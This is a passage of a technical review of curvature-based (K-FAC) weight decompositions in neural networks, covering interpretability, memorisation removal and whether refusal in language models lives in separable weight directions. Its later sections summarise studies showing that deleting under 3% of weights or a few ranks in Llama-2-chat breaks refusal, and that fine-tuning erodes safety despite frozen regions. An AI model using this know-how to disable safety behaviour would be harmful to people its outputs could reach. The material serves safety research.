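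The animal or vehicle label explained only 54% of the variance along this direction, so the rest might have been noise or a second function. They also intervened by setting the activation along the direction to the average for the image's true class. This raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%, which supports their interpretation of the direction.

A second test used five small transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113. Such networks represent numbers as waves of a few frequencies, so the researchers counted how many basis directions contained essentially one frequency. The Local Interaction Basis had no consistent advantage over principal components. Its count was equal in three networks, slightly lower in one, and much higher (13 against 5) in the last. It was better at leaving out directions that varied a lot but had no effect later in the network. In the middle layer, the researchers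 counted about 14 apparently irrelevant principal components across the five networks, but only 3 irrelevant directions in the Local Interaction Basis.

The results for language models were disappointing. In GPT-2 small, the first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, and position explained about 97% of their variance. A random selection of other directions was "not particularly interpretable". For one of them, most of the strongest activations came from the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, but that description didn't explain its moderate activations, so the description would fail the prediction requirement in the test of interpretability. Principal components gave very similar results.

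The two bases also differed little in how densely their features interacted. In either basis, the researchers could cut 80% to 95% of the interactions between layers of GPT-2 small before the loss rose by 0.1. The new basis allowed slightly more cuts, but the difference was noisy. It did better in TinyStories-1M, a much smaller language model. The researchers used only 500 sequences to compute the gradients for GPT-2 small. More data might improve the basis somewhat, but they doubted it would matter in practice. They speculated that language models don't represent their features in a basis with at most as many directions as dimensions.

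That explanation is plausible but hard to distinguish from others, such as that some features aren't directions at all. The comparison with principal components is perhaps more useful evidence, because they are the eigenvectors of A except that the mean is subtracted first. In GPT-2 small, a real language model, human readers couldn't say what most of the components they looked at represented. That model has had no safety training, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a refusal feature would be an exception, as the animal direction was in the image networks.

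### Grouping known mechanisms

A basis can fail even if the curvature it comes from contains useful information. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, an experiment on the website of the interpretability company Goodfire, Mayner instead tested K-FAC as a measure of similarity between weight components that another method had already found.

That method was usually *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD, 2025), which splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents. These subcomponents don't have to be orthogonal, and there can be more of them than the rank of the matrix. As Goodfire explains, SPD learns to predict how much of each subcomponent it can remove on a given input without changing the output. A subcomponent's causal importance is high when little of it can be removed. Since one mechanism may consist of several subcomponents,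 a further step groups them, which requires some measure of which ones belong together.

Mayner took 20 published decompositions of small networks with known mechanisms and changed only this measure. Coactivation compares subcomponents by whether they are causally important on the same inputs. Fisher cosine compares them by the gradients at their outputs, and K-FAC combines activation and gradient information. Mayner preregistered the prediction that Fisher cosine would beat coactivation. The score was the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which is 1 when two groupings agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. The planted benchmark in the last column is a separate set of 27 constructed decompositions.

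| Similarity measure | Mean ARI, 20 networks | Pairwise AUC, 20 networks | Mean ARI, planted benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coactivation | 0.992 | 0.997 | −0.002 |
| K-FAC | 0.248 | 0.942 | 0.314 |
| Fisher cosine | −0.012 | 0.422 | 0.361 |

The prediction was badly wrong for the 20 networks, where coactivation recovered the mechanisms almost perfectly and Fisher cosine did no better than chance. K-FAC's results differed greatly between the two families of networks. It scored 0.80 on the five networks decomposed with VPD, but the overall mean implies an average of only about 0.06 on the 15 SPD networks. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* introduces VPD, which is newer than SPD and tests components with adversarial ablations.

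The pairwise AUC is the chance that two subcomponents from the same mechanism get a higher similarity than two from different mechanisms. K-FAC can score 0.94 on this measure but have an ARI of only 0.25 because most pairs come from different mechanisms, so even a small error rate produces many false matches. For example, 100 mechanisms with two subcomponents each give 100 true pairs (from the same mechanism) and 19,800 false ones. If 5% of the false pairs look as similar as a typical true pair, they outnumber the true pairs by almost ten to one. K-FAC therefore contains information about which subcomponents work together, but a clustering algorithm may not be able to recover the groups from it.

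K-FAC beat coactivation on the planted benchmark, but only because coactivation didn't work there. Coactivation's pairwise AUC was 0.47, below the 0.60 that Mayner had set in advance as the minimum for a working baseline. The result suggests that curvature can help when coactivation information is missing, at least in networks built this way.

Mayner then tested a language model with 67 million parameters, whose weight matrices Goodfire had decomposed with VPD. The original plan required test texts from separate documents, but the data didn't show which document each text came from, so Mayner committed to an amended plan before computing any test results. Each measure sorted the subcomponents into 1,024 groups, and the score was how much switching off groups damaged the model's predictions, so lower was better. K-FAC did worse than coactivation, scoring 0.0109 higher (interval 0.0101 to 0.0117).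 A control that ignored the direction of the gradients also did worse than coactivation, but by less (0.0070).

The difference was large for particular behaviours. For example, the model predicts "her" after "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to". Removing the groups that coactivation had selected for this behaviour lowered the log-probability of "her" by 14.2 nats, and keeping only those groups restored 99.9% of the effect. Removing K-FAC's groups lowered it by 1.8 nats, and keeping only those groups restored 0.1%. The curvature-based groups disturbed unrelated text less, but we would expect that from groups that contribute little to the behaviour. Coactivation also had an advantage in these tests because it comes from causal importance, which SPD and VPD train to predict the effects of removing components.

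None of this tests the curvature eigenbasis itself, because the components came from SPD and VPD, and Mayner never rotated a matrix into the eigenvectors of A and G. The experiment does weaken one argument for the eigenbasis, that parts of the same mechanism should be close together in the geometry K-FAC defines.

Curvature may be more useful for ranking components than for finding them. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, rewrites a one-layer transformer as direct connections between tokens, features and outputs. It then uses the Fisher matrix to estimate how much removing each connection would change the predictions. The largest connection from the token "IN" to an output promoted "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Ranking by the Fisher estimate instead of by size moved this connection far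 down the list. Removing the 70% of connections with the lowest estimates raised the loss by only 0.01 nats.

Most of the connections with the highest estimates were helpful, but some were harmful. The researchers thought finding a better basis would help interpretability more than refining the estimate.

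## What has K-FAC separated in language models?

The best evidence that a curvature eigenbasis separates anything in a full-sized language model comes from work on memorisation, where a model recites passages of its training text word for word. Merullo and colleagues suppressed most of this recitation in OLMo-2 models with 7 billion and 1 billion parameters by deleting low-curvature components from a few weight matrices. They used these models partly because the pretraining text is public, which let them check what the models had memorised.

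### Sharp for one passage, flat on average

K-FAC averages curvature over many passages, which places memorised text among the low-curvature components. Earlier research had looked at single memorised examples and found that the loss curves sharply. If a model has stored an exact sequence, a slight change to the weights involved spoils the recitation, and the loss on that passage jumps.

Suppose the statistics come from a million passages, and the model recites one of them using a weight direction it uses for no other passage. If the curvature along this direction is 500 on that passage and zero on the rest, the average is 0.0005. A direction that helps with grammar might have a curvature of only 1 on every passage, but its average is also 1, two thousand times as high. Averaging therefore dilutes the curvature of directions peculiar to single examples. Merullo and colleagues write that these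 directions largely cancel in the average, but Fisher curvature is never negative, so it can't cancel.

The same reasoning applies to anything rare. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a plain-language account of the study, associates low curvature with memorised content "and other rarely-used patterns".

Before editing anything, Merullo and colleagues measured how strongly memorised and ordinary text activated different parts of the basis. At the input to the MLP in layer 22 of the 7B model, memorised text activated the bottom half of the eigenvectors 23.1% more strongly than ordinary text. Ordinary text activated the top tenth 26% more strongly than memorised text, and the relative activation shifted in one direction across the bands in between. Both kinds of text activated both ends of the spectrum, so they differed only in degree.

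### Deleting the flat components

The researchers edited two of the three MLP matrices in each of three late layers, keeping 60% of the curvature mass in each matrix. They then gave the model the first 64 tokens of memorised training passages and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. A second test used 512 historical quotations, each with its last eight tokens removed. The researchers had not used these quotations to choose the settings.

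They compared the edit with two other methods. BalancedSubnet learns which individual weights to switch off by raising the loss on known memorised passages while keeping it low on other text. The other method uses the singular value decomposition (SVD) to split a matrix into orthogonal rank-one components, based only on the matrix itself, and then deletes the smallest components. In the table, a continuation is near-verbatim if it is at least 75% similar to the original. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

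| Model and edit | Passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Quotations near-verbatim | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 19.04 |
| 7B, K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 23.8% | 22.84 |
| 7B, SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 30.4% | 22.49 |
| 7B, BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 79.0% | 23.59 |
| 1B, unedited | 98.5% | 98.5% | 99.0% | 23.19 |
| 1B, K-FAC | 2.8% | 27.7% | 39.9% | 26.53 |
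| 1B, SVD | 3.2% | 39.6% | 48.5% | 26.94 |
| 1B, BalancedSubnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 66.0% | 25.41 |

BalancedSubnet worked well on passages like those it had trained on, but the 7B model still reproduced 60% of the quotations. The K-FAC edit generalised much better to the quotations. This is good evidence that memorised texts share a common region of the curvature spectrum, even if each text has its own directions within that region.

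The edit raised perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8, an extra 0.18 nats of loss per token, and Goodfire concedes that the method can be "heavy-handed". It also did not completely erase the memorised text. When the researchers shifted the position of the prompt within a passage, the average length of exact recitation doubled from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They also expect memorised text to resurface after further training.

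### What else the edit damaged

Merullo and colleagues then tested the edited 7B model on ordinary benchmarks. It kept 95–106% of its original score on logical reasoning and 93–99% on open-book questions, where the prompt supplies the source text. It kept 74–86% on closed-book questions, which require it to recall facts, and 66–74% on mathematics.

The mathematical errors were often mistakes in calculation. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model followed the same steps as the original to reach 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. On MMLU-Pro, a collection of hard exam questions, editing lowered the mathematics score from 23.4% to 15.8%, while the computer science score stayed at about 26%.

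These ranges come from a selection of benchmarks, and the full results are less consistent. On a test of multi-step arithmetic, the score fell from 29.2% to 11.6%, about 40% of its original value. On a test of following directions, which looks more like reasoning than recall, it fell from 70.8% to 62.4%. On Boolean expressions, it rose from 76.4% to 81.2%.

The results for factual recall are the most relevant to refusal. Accuracy on the most common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points, but on the rarest, such as a company's chief executive, it fell by 78% relative to the original model. The researchers ranked the facts using an earlier OLMo model with different training data, so the ranking is approximate. Rarity apparently makes an ability vulnerable to this edit even when the model isn't reciting a fixed passage.

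Low curvature therefore isn't a marker of memorisation alone. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised the sums in the arithmetic results, or may calculate them with precise directions that few other tasks use. Their measurements can't distinguish these explanations, and a similar ambiguity would arise if the edit damaged refusal.

### How much the basis matters

The SVD edit, which doesn't use curvature, did about as well as K-FAC on the 7B model. Its recitation rate on training passages and its perplexity were both slightly lower. K-FAC did better on exact quotations by about seven of the 512, which could easily be chance. Its advantage was larger on near-verbatim quotations (6.6 percentage points) and on exact quotations in the 1B model (almost 12 points). So the choice of basis probably does matter, but the main result for the 7B model is weak evidence of that.

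In the language-model comparison, the methods also differed in more than their basis. Each used its own best settings, and the best SVD edit changed only layer 21, whereas K-FAC changed layers 23 to 25.

An experiment on an image classifier gives a cleaner comparison of K-FAC and SVD because both methods edited the same layers. In training, 10% of the classifier's images had random labels, which it could learn only by memorising them. Each edit cut the share of random labels it reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%. The classifier gave the true label for 66.5% of those images after the K-FAC edit and 58.9% after the SVD edit, compared with 10.5% before editing. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7% with K-FAC and to 67.8% with SVD.

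One reason the two methods might agree is that each uses part of the estimated increase in loss from deleting a component, ½ λ_i μ_j C_ij². Curvature mass leaves out the component's size, and SVD leaves out its curvature. If training makes weights large along the inputs that matter most, either part alone roughly indicates the full increase. Merullo and colleagues suggest such an alignment but didn't test it directly. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, a Hugging Face project page, proposes to rank components by λ_i μ_j C_ij² in the 1B model and compare the result with curvature mass. The page lists only expected results, so the comparison has yet to be made.

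The researchers needed labelled data as well as the curvature spectrum to target memorisation. Computing A and G requires no labels, but they used known memorised passages to choose which layers to edit and how much to delete. They kept separate passages for the final test, so this doesn't undermine the recitation rates. The pattern may also depend on training, since heavier weight decay (a penalty on large weights) usually sharpened the separation between bands in the image classifiers.

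At best, the result concerns broad bands of the spectrum. The study did not try to identify what any single component represented, so it provides no evidence on interpretability as the earlier test defines it. An edit can remove a behaviour by deleting a large, mixed set of components, few of which are related to that behaviour.

### Two predictions for refusal

Neither the main experiments nor the appendices measure refusal or harmful compliance. The 7B model also appears to be the pretrained version, which would rarely refuse requests. No published study seems to have applied this edit to a safety-trained model and counted its refusals.

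*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to locating refusal in a K-FAC spectrum, since it measures both curvature and refusal. But its curvature describes how the loss responds to changes in a vector added to the activations. It involves no weight components, so the results can't show where refusal lies in that spectrum.

What follows is therefore inference. The memorisation study supports two opposite predictions about refusal, depending on which of its features one emphasises.

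The first is that refusal has high curvature because many requests share the same mechanism. If requests about poisons, fraud and weapons all depend on the same final steps, as Lindsey and colleagues' tracing suggests, their contributions to the curvature should add up along the same directions. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) also argues that alignment is concentrated in a few high-curvature directions. If this holds for the curvature K-FAC measures, deleting the low-curvature components should harm refusal about as little as it harms logical reasoning.

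The second prediction is that refusal has low curvature because it is rare in the text used to compute the curvature statistics. A refusal component would then resemble the components behind rare facts. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* gives this some indirect support. It studies how later training on pretraining text reverses fine-tuning in Pythia-70M, a small language model. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss mattered more when the fine-tuning data had contained less pretraining text. A behaviour learned from narrow data may thus have high curvature on its own examples but low curvature when averaged over ordinary text, as a memorised passage does.

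Both predictions can hold for the same component. Suppose a refusal component has a curvature of 50 on harmful requests and 0.01 on all other text, while a typical component has a curvature of 1 on all text. If one passage in 10,000 is a harmful request, the refusal component's average curvature is 0.015, near the bottom of the spectrum. If 5% of passages are harmful requests, its average is about 2.5, above the typical component. The two are equal at roughly 2%. Results from a safety-specific matrix therefore don't show where refusal lies in a basis computed from general text. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), for example, computes its matrix from harmful prompts with refusals as the targets.

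High curvature on ordinary text would also be ambiguous. Refusing a request depends on components that process its meaning, and these components process harmless requests too. They would have high curvature even in a model that never refused anything. Activation of the highest-curvature directions by harmful requests would therefore be weak evidence about refusal, unless harmless requests of the same form activated them less.

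A first experiment could measure activations, as Merullo and colleagues did, without deleting anything from the model. Their method would work equally well with harmful requests and matched harmless ones in place of memorised and ordinary text. Repeating the measurements in two bases, one computed from pretraining text and one from a mixture that includes refusals, would show whether refusal moves up the spectrum when it is more common in the text used to compute the basis. An ablation would still be needed to show that the model depends on the components where refusal appears.

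### Editing along flat directions

Developers can also use low-curvature directions to change one behaviour and leave the others alone, if moving the weights along those directions barely changes the predictions on ordinary text. Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) applied this idea in *CrispEdit* to model editing, which means correcting or inserting facts without retraining the whole model. They computed K-FAC statistics from Wikipedia text for five MLP layers, then fine-tuned the model on the new facts, removing the high-curvature part of the gradient at every step.

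After CrispEdit made 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct from one standard data set, the model gave the new answer to 80.5% of prompts in a question-and-answer format, compared with 46.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also had much larger side effects. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it lowered the model's score from 73.5% to 50.0%, while the CrispEdit version scored 76.0%. Each benchmark used only 200 questions, so a difference of two or three points means little. CrispEdit gave weaker protection to a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, whose score for following instructions fell from 48.3% to 32.8%.

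Ikram and colleagues also compare K-FAC with using the activation covariance alone. They prove that any change to a layer that preserves the layer's outputs on the reference text has zero curvature, but a change with zero curvature can still alter those outputs. A method that uses only activations therefore rules out some harmless changes. In a small image classifier, where they could compute the exact Hessian, K-FAC gave nearly as good a trade-off between old and new tasks as the Hessian, while the activation covariance did clearly worse.

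A control by Azizi and colleagues supports the same conclusion, though for their own kind of curvature. The 15 directions along which activations varied most had an average cosine of 0.077 with the 15 most sharply curved directions, about as low as for two random subspaces. So an eigenvector of A with a large eigenvalue may have little influence on what the model does.

In *CurvDelta*, Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to forget facts about invented authors, restricting the weight changes to low-curvature, high-curvature or random directions. They used the same number of dimensions in each case, a comparison the memorisation study lacked. The low-curvature version forgot more and kept its general performance. The other two lost general performance at the highest learning rate and still forgot less. So choosing directions by curvature helps beyond limiting how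 many directions an edit can use.

Their results also show that, on text the model was supposed to retain, predictions changed more than K-FAC's quadratic estimate implied, although the measured and estimated changes rose and fell together. K-FAC therefore seems better suited to ranking edits of this size than to estimating how much they change those predictions.

None of this work tests safety. Ikram and colleagues checked general knowledge, instruction-following, truthfulness, science questions and mathematics, and mention editing out harmful output only as future work. Xiao and colleagues' main experiments cover mathematics, programming and forgetting. Llama-3-8B-Instruct is safety-trained, so counting its refusals before and after the edits would have been easy. It would also have been informative, because statistics from Wikipedia protect only the abilities that Wikipedia text exercises.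 If refusal has low curvature on such text, an edit could weaken it without changing any capability score.

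## Do any weight directions serve safety alone?

If some weight directions served only refusal, developers could protect them while training a model on something else. Two studies seem to disagree about whether such directions exist. Wei and colleagues found small regions of Llama-2-chat, an older family of open models from Meta, whose removal broke refusal with little loss of utility. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) found no subspace that served safety without also serving useful learning. Neither study computed a curvature eigenbasis, but Wei and colleagues came close to using the activation half of one.

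### ActSVD and the activation covariance

Wei and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-chat a set of harmful requests and kept the replies that refused. For each weight matrix W, they stored the input activation at every token of these replies as a column of a matrix X, so WX contains the layer's outputs. Their method, ActSVD, finds the matrix Ŵ of rank at most r that best preserves those outputs, by minimising the sum of squared changes

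‖WX − ŴX‖².

The solution is Ŵ = UUᵀW, where the columns of U are the r leading left singular vectors of WX.

The left singular vectors of a matrix are the eigenvectors of that matrix times its own transpose. With n tokens, the activation covariance is A = XXᵀ/n, so

(WX)(WX)ᵀ = W(XXᵀ)Wᵀ = n WAWᵀ.

ActSVD's directions are therefore the eigenvectors of WAWᵀ, the uncentred covariance of the layer's outputs. The eigenvalue for a direction u is the mean square of the output along u. Each direction also defines a rank-one piece of W, u(Wᵀu)ᵀ, which Wei and colleagues call a rank.

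K-FAC's components are also rank-one, but K-FAC pairs every eigenvector of G with every eigenvector of A. ActSVD gives each output direction u only one input vector, Wᵀu, and ignores G. The small matrix in the earlier deletion example shows the difference. Its A had eigenvalues 9 and 1, and its G had eigenvalues 4 and 1. WAWᵀ has eigenvalues of about 11.2 and 2.9, and its top eigenvector lies 22° from u₂, the output direction to which the predictions are less sensitive. Deleting the top ActSVD component changes the output almost four times as much as deleting the second, but the estimated rise in loss is only about one and a half times as large (8.0 against 5.2).

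### Subtracting what ordinary replies need

Refusals are also fluent English responses to questions, so a layer's outputs during refusals contain much that is necessary for ordinary replies. To allow for this, Wei and colleagues ran ActSVD again on ordinary instructions and replies, after filtering out anything related to safety. They then deleted only the part of the leading safety directions orthogonal to the leading utility directions.

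Suppose ordinary replies depend on the output direction (1, 0) and the leading safety direction is (0.8, 0.6). Deleting the whole safety direction turns an ordinary output of (1, 0) into (0.36, −0.48), which loses nearly two thirds of the component that ordinary replies need. Deleting only the orthogonal part turns it into (1, −0.48), which preserves that component but still shifts the output along a direction that ordinary replies use little. The same deletion turns an output of (0.8, 0.6), as in a refusal, into (0.8, 0), removing the component that distinguished it from an ordinary reply.

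They applied the same idea to individual weights, using a score called SNIP. The score is the absolute value of a weight times the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight, and it estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. They averaged the scores over each data set, then removed the weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary replies.

### What the deletions did to Llama-2-chat

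Both methods broke refusal in the 7B model by changing a small part of it. Deleting less than 3% of the weights raised the harmful compliance rate under ordinary use from zero to as much as 92%. Deleting about 2.5% of the ranks raised it to around 70%. With the ranks deleted, the rate exceeded 90% in most tests that added adversarial prompts or manipulated how replies were sampled.

The intact model's mean accuracy on the six utility tasks was 0.58. It stayed between 0.57 and 0.59 after the rank deletions but fell to about 0.51 when the weight deletions broke refusal most completely. Three of the tasks offer two possible answers and three offer four, so guessing would score about 0.375. The fall to 0.51 therefore removed about a third of the model's margin over guessing. The rank method was more selective but removed refusal less completely. This trade-off was sharper in the 13B model, where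 four of the five best rank deletions kept accuracy at 0.60 or more but raised ordinary harmful compliance only to between 30% and 41%. The fifth raised compliance to 91%, but accuracy fell to 0.52.

The results were much worse without the subtraction. When Wei and colleagues removed only the top safety rank out of 4,096 from each matrix, the 7B model's accuracy fell from 0.58 to 0.38, which is no better than guessing. They suggest that removing such regions can leave a model unable to write grammatical text, which in turn undermines its safety behaviour, as in the invented example earlier.

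The leading eigenvector of the refusal data was therefore not selective for refusal, and most of the selectivity came from the contrast with ordinary text. One likely reason is that the data were not centred, so their mean can dominate the top eigenvector, as it can in A. A curvature eigenbasis computed from refusals alone would probably have the same problem, which strengthens the case for using harmless text as a comparison set.

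Wei and colleagues repeated the weight-level search using only the opening words that signal a refusal, such as "I am sorry", instead of whole replies, and found a very similar trade-off between harmful compliance and accuracy. The located weights may therefore have more to do with starting a refusal than with recognising harm, and a measure that counts missing refusal phrases can't distinguish the two.

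### Freezing the located weights

Freezing the weights that scored highest for safety mostly failed to preserve refusal during fine-tuning, which suggests that these weights don't contain all of it. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B model on harmless instructions, which can weaken refusal, and froze different shares of the weights, starting with the highest-scoring. With the most training data, the harmful compliance rate reached 94% when they froze nothing, 94% when they froze about half of all weights, and 89% when they froze two thirds. Freezing helped much only with the least data, where freezing two thirds of the weights cut the rate from 53% to 23%. Even that reduction may not be specific to safety, since a model with most of its weights frozen learns less of anything.

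Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new ways to bypass the original mechanism. If so, a region can be necessary for refusal before fine-tuning, and protecting it can still fail to preserve refusal afterwards. However, the evidence on freezing is mixed. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, cite two 2025 studies in which freezing a located safety region preserved safety during fine-tuning.

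Wei and colleagues also measured how much the safety and utility regions overlapped in each layer, and found less overlap in MLP matrices than in attention matrices, both for individual weights and for ranks. This is mildly encouraging for K-FAC, because researchers using it on language models have so far mostly applied it to MLP matrices.

### Directions taken from training updates

Several methods for protecting safety during fine-tuning assume that a safety subspace exists. SafeLoRA defines one from the difference between the weights of a model's aligned and unaligned versions, according to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026). If a later fine-tuning update differs too much from its projection onto that subspace, SafeLoRA replaces the update with the projection. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) splits the pretrained weights by singular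 value, treats the components with large values as relevant to safety and freezes them, and trains the rest. Wei and colleagues' result for the top safety rank suggests that these large components may serve general ability at least as much as safety.

Ponkshe and colleagues tested the assumption on five Llama and Qwen models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. For each weight matrix, they computed the alignment update, Δ_A = W_aligned − W_base, and took its top k left singular vectors as the columns of U_k. The projection P_k = U_kU_kᵀ splits any later fine-tuning update Δ_T into P_kΔ_T, the part inside the candidate safety subspace, and (I − P_k)Δ_T, the part outside it. They could then add either part to the aligned model and measure the resulting model's behaviour.

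The energy-kept ratio describes how much of the later update lies inside the subspace:

E_k = ‖P_kΔ_T‖² / ‖Δ_T‖².

A random k-dimensional subspace of an M-dimensional output space would keep about k/M of an update's energy on average. In the first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned each aligned model separately on mathematics problems and on harmful answers. For both kinds of update, the fraction of energy kept rose linearly with k, and the leading alignment directions, the supposed safety subspace, kept no more energy than random directions did.

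The directions did differ in their effects. The table below gives results for keeping a quarter of the directions. Utility is accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics test. Harmfulness is the average score, from 1 (least harmful) to 5, that GPT-4o-mini gave the model's replies to harmful requests.

| Model | Utility: aligned → fully fine-tuned | Leading quarter | Random quarter | Harmfulness: aligned → fully fine-tuned | Leading quarter | Random quarter |
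|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.13 → 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.05 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.65 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.61 → 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.50 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.74 → 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.40 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.20 → 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the leading alignment directions amplify useful and harmful updates alike, so they represent general sensitivity, not safety specifically. The smaller models fit this description well. In Qwen-2.5 1.5B, the leading quarter of the directions reproduced a little under half of the full effect on both measures, about twice as much as a random quarter.

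The 7B models fit this pattern less well. In Llama-2 7B, the leading quarter of directions reproduced 36% of the increase in harmfulness and 40% of the gain in mathematics, compared with 10% and 30% for a random quarter. In Qwen-2.5 7B, the leading directions amplified harmfulness but gave no advantage in mathematics. The mathematics gains in these models were small, so rounding matters, and one subject is a narrow measure of utility. Still, the leading directions in the larger models may be somewhat selective for safety.

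### Filtering out harm

The second experiment tested whether a developer could filter harm out of an update trained on mixed data. The researchers fine-tuned the aligned models on 80% mathematics problems and 20% harmful answers. In Llama-2 7B, this raised mathematics accuracy from 0.20 to 0.30 and harmfulness from 1.74 to 3.08. They then removed the part of the update inside the alignment subspace.

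Utility and harmfulness fell together. Removing the leading directions reduced utility more sharply than removing random ones did, but reduced harmfulness at a similar rate, so this filter was, if anything, worse than a random one. In two of the Qwen models, the researchers also checked that the edits hadn't lowered scores on a general knowledge test or made the models refuse harmless requests, either of which could have distorted the harmfulness scores. In one of these models, they tried projecting one layer at a time, and no layer they tested separated safety from useful learning.

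Alignment training also teaches a model to follow instructions, so an alignment update is unlikely to serve safety alone. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore repeated the experiments with base models they had tuned only on safe replies, and found the same pattern. But this tuning made the models only slightly safer. The tuned Llama-2 7B scored 3.54 for harmfulness, compared with 4.27 for the base model and 1.74 for Meta's aligned version. Because the update produced so little refusal, it is a poor place to look for a refusal mechanism. A further test in Llama-3.2 1B used direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, and gave consistent results.

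### What subspace overlap can detect

The leading alignment directions might simply be the wrong candidates. The third experiment therefore compared whole updates with each other. Let Q_V and Q_W be orthonormal bases for the leading subspaces of two updates, with dimensions k_V and k_W chosen so that each contains a set share of its update's energy. The overlap is

‖Q_VᵀQ_W‖² / min(k_V, k_W),

which is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 when one contains the other. Two random subspaces of a d-dimensional space have an expected overlap of max(k_V, k_W)/d. Wei and colleagues used the same formula to compare their safety and utility ranks.

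The updates from alignment and harmful fine-tuning were never the pair that overlapped most, in any layer of any model, although all pairs overlapped more than random subspaces would. If safety had its own subspace, we might expect these two updates to overlap most, since one builds up refusal and the other breaks it down. Their opposite effects don't matter here, because reversing an update leaves its subspace unchanged. In the models' upper layers, the useful and harmful updates overlapped most. In the models tuned only on safe replies, the useful update and the safety update overlapped most.

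This is good evidence that fine-tuning mostly changes the same directions whatever the data contain, but weaker evidence that no safety direction exists. The useful and harmful updates both came from short training runs with the same settings and starting weights, which could make them similar for reasons unrelated to their content. The overlap measure is also insensitive to small shared parts. Two random 100-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space have an expected overlap of 0.024, and having one direction exactly in common would raise it only to about 0.034. The measure could therefore easily miss a single direction responsible for refusal among a hundred others.

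The last experiment applied the same measure to activations. Ponkshe and colleagues ran 5,000 mathematics problems and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts through the models, then compared the leading subspaces of each set's activations. The two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the mathematics problems. The researchers take this as evidence that harmful prompts have no distinct region of activation space.

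However, two groups of activations can share nearly all their leading directions and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose harmful prompts give activations near (10, 1) and harmless ones give activations near (10, −1). The leading directions of the two groups have an overlap of 0.96, but the sign of the second coordinate separates the groups. Something similar may well happen in real models. Wei and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the output of each of Llama-2-7B-chat's 1,024 attention heads, and around half of the classifiers distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with more than 95% accuracy. Removing the heads with the most accurate classifiers broke refusal less selectively than removing the weights found by the contrast, so information about harm was present in many places that refusal may not depend on.

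### Why both results can hold

The two studies took their directions from different objects and asked different questions about them.

| | Wei and colleagues | Ponkshe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the directions | A layer's outputs while the model refuses | The change in weights from alignment or safety training |
| Subtraction of utility directions | Yes, in the successful version | No |
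| What they edited | The aligned model's own weights | A later fine-tuning update |
| Main question | Does refusal fail without the directions? | Do the directions contain only safety? |

Both studies found that the leading directions of safety-related data, with nothing subtracted from them, also matter for utility. Wei and colleagues found that removing one rank ruined the model, and Ponkshe and colleagues found that keeping the leading alignment directions also improved mathematics. Ponkshe and colleagues didn't subtract the directions of useful updates from those of the alignment update, so their experiments don't rule out a smaller remainder that is more specific to safety.

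Wei and colleagues show only that removing a region damages refusal much more than it damages performance on six multiple-choice tasks. The region might still contribute to abilities that those tasks don't test, such as declining politely for other reasons. They also did not show that the region could produce refusals by itself. The first study's result should worry a developer who wants to know how easily someone could disable refusal, and the second's should worry one who plans to preserve safety by projecting updates onto a subspace.

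Ponkshe and colleagues also accept that researchers can find directions that control refusal in a given model. They dispute the stronger claim that some subspace encodes only safety and survives further training.

Later work suggests that the contrast with ordinary data identifies a real difference between weights. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) looks for weights that help a model write harmful answers once its refusals have failed. It uses a version of SNIP that keeps the sign of each weight's score, which separates weights that promote harmful answers from weights that suppress them, and it excludes weights important for ordinary tasks. Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters sharply reduced harmful answers under several kinds of attack. The edited models mostly kept their utility. Their largest loss was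 in following instructions, partly because they refused too often.

Orgad and colleagues could not separate factual knowledge from other abilities using the same procedure, so subtracting a utility set does not isolate every ability. Removing the next-ranked weights, or an equal number of random weights, did not reproduce the effect on harmful answers. They also found that harmful answers were easier to separate from utility in aligned models than in their pretrained versions, which suggests that alignment training reorganises more than refusal. They caution that the located weights are necessary for harmful answers but are not the whole mechanism, since a model that kept only those weights would not work. The study also concerns how models write harmful answers, and refusal might be organised differently.

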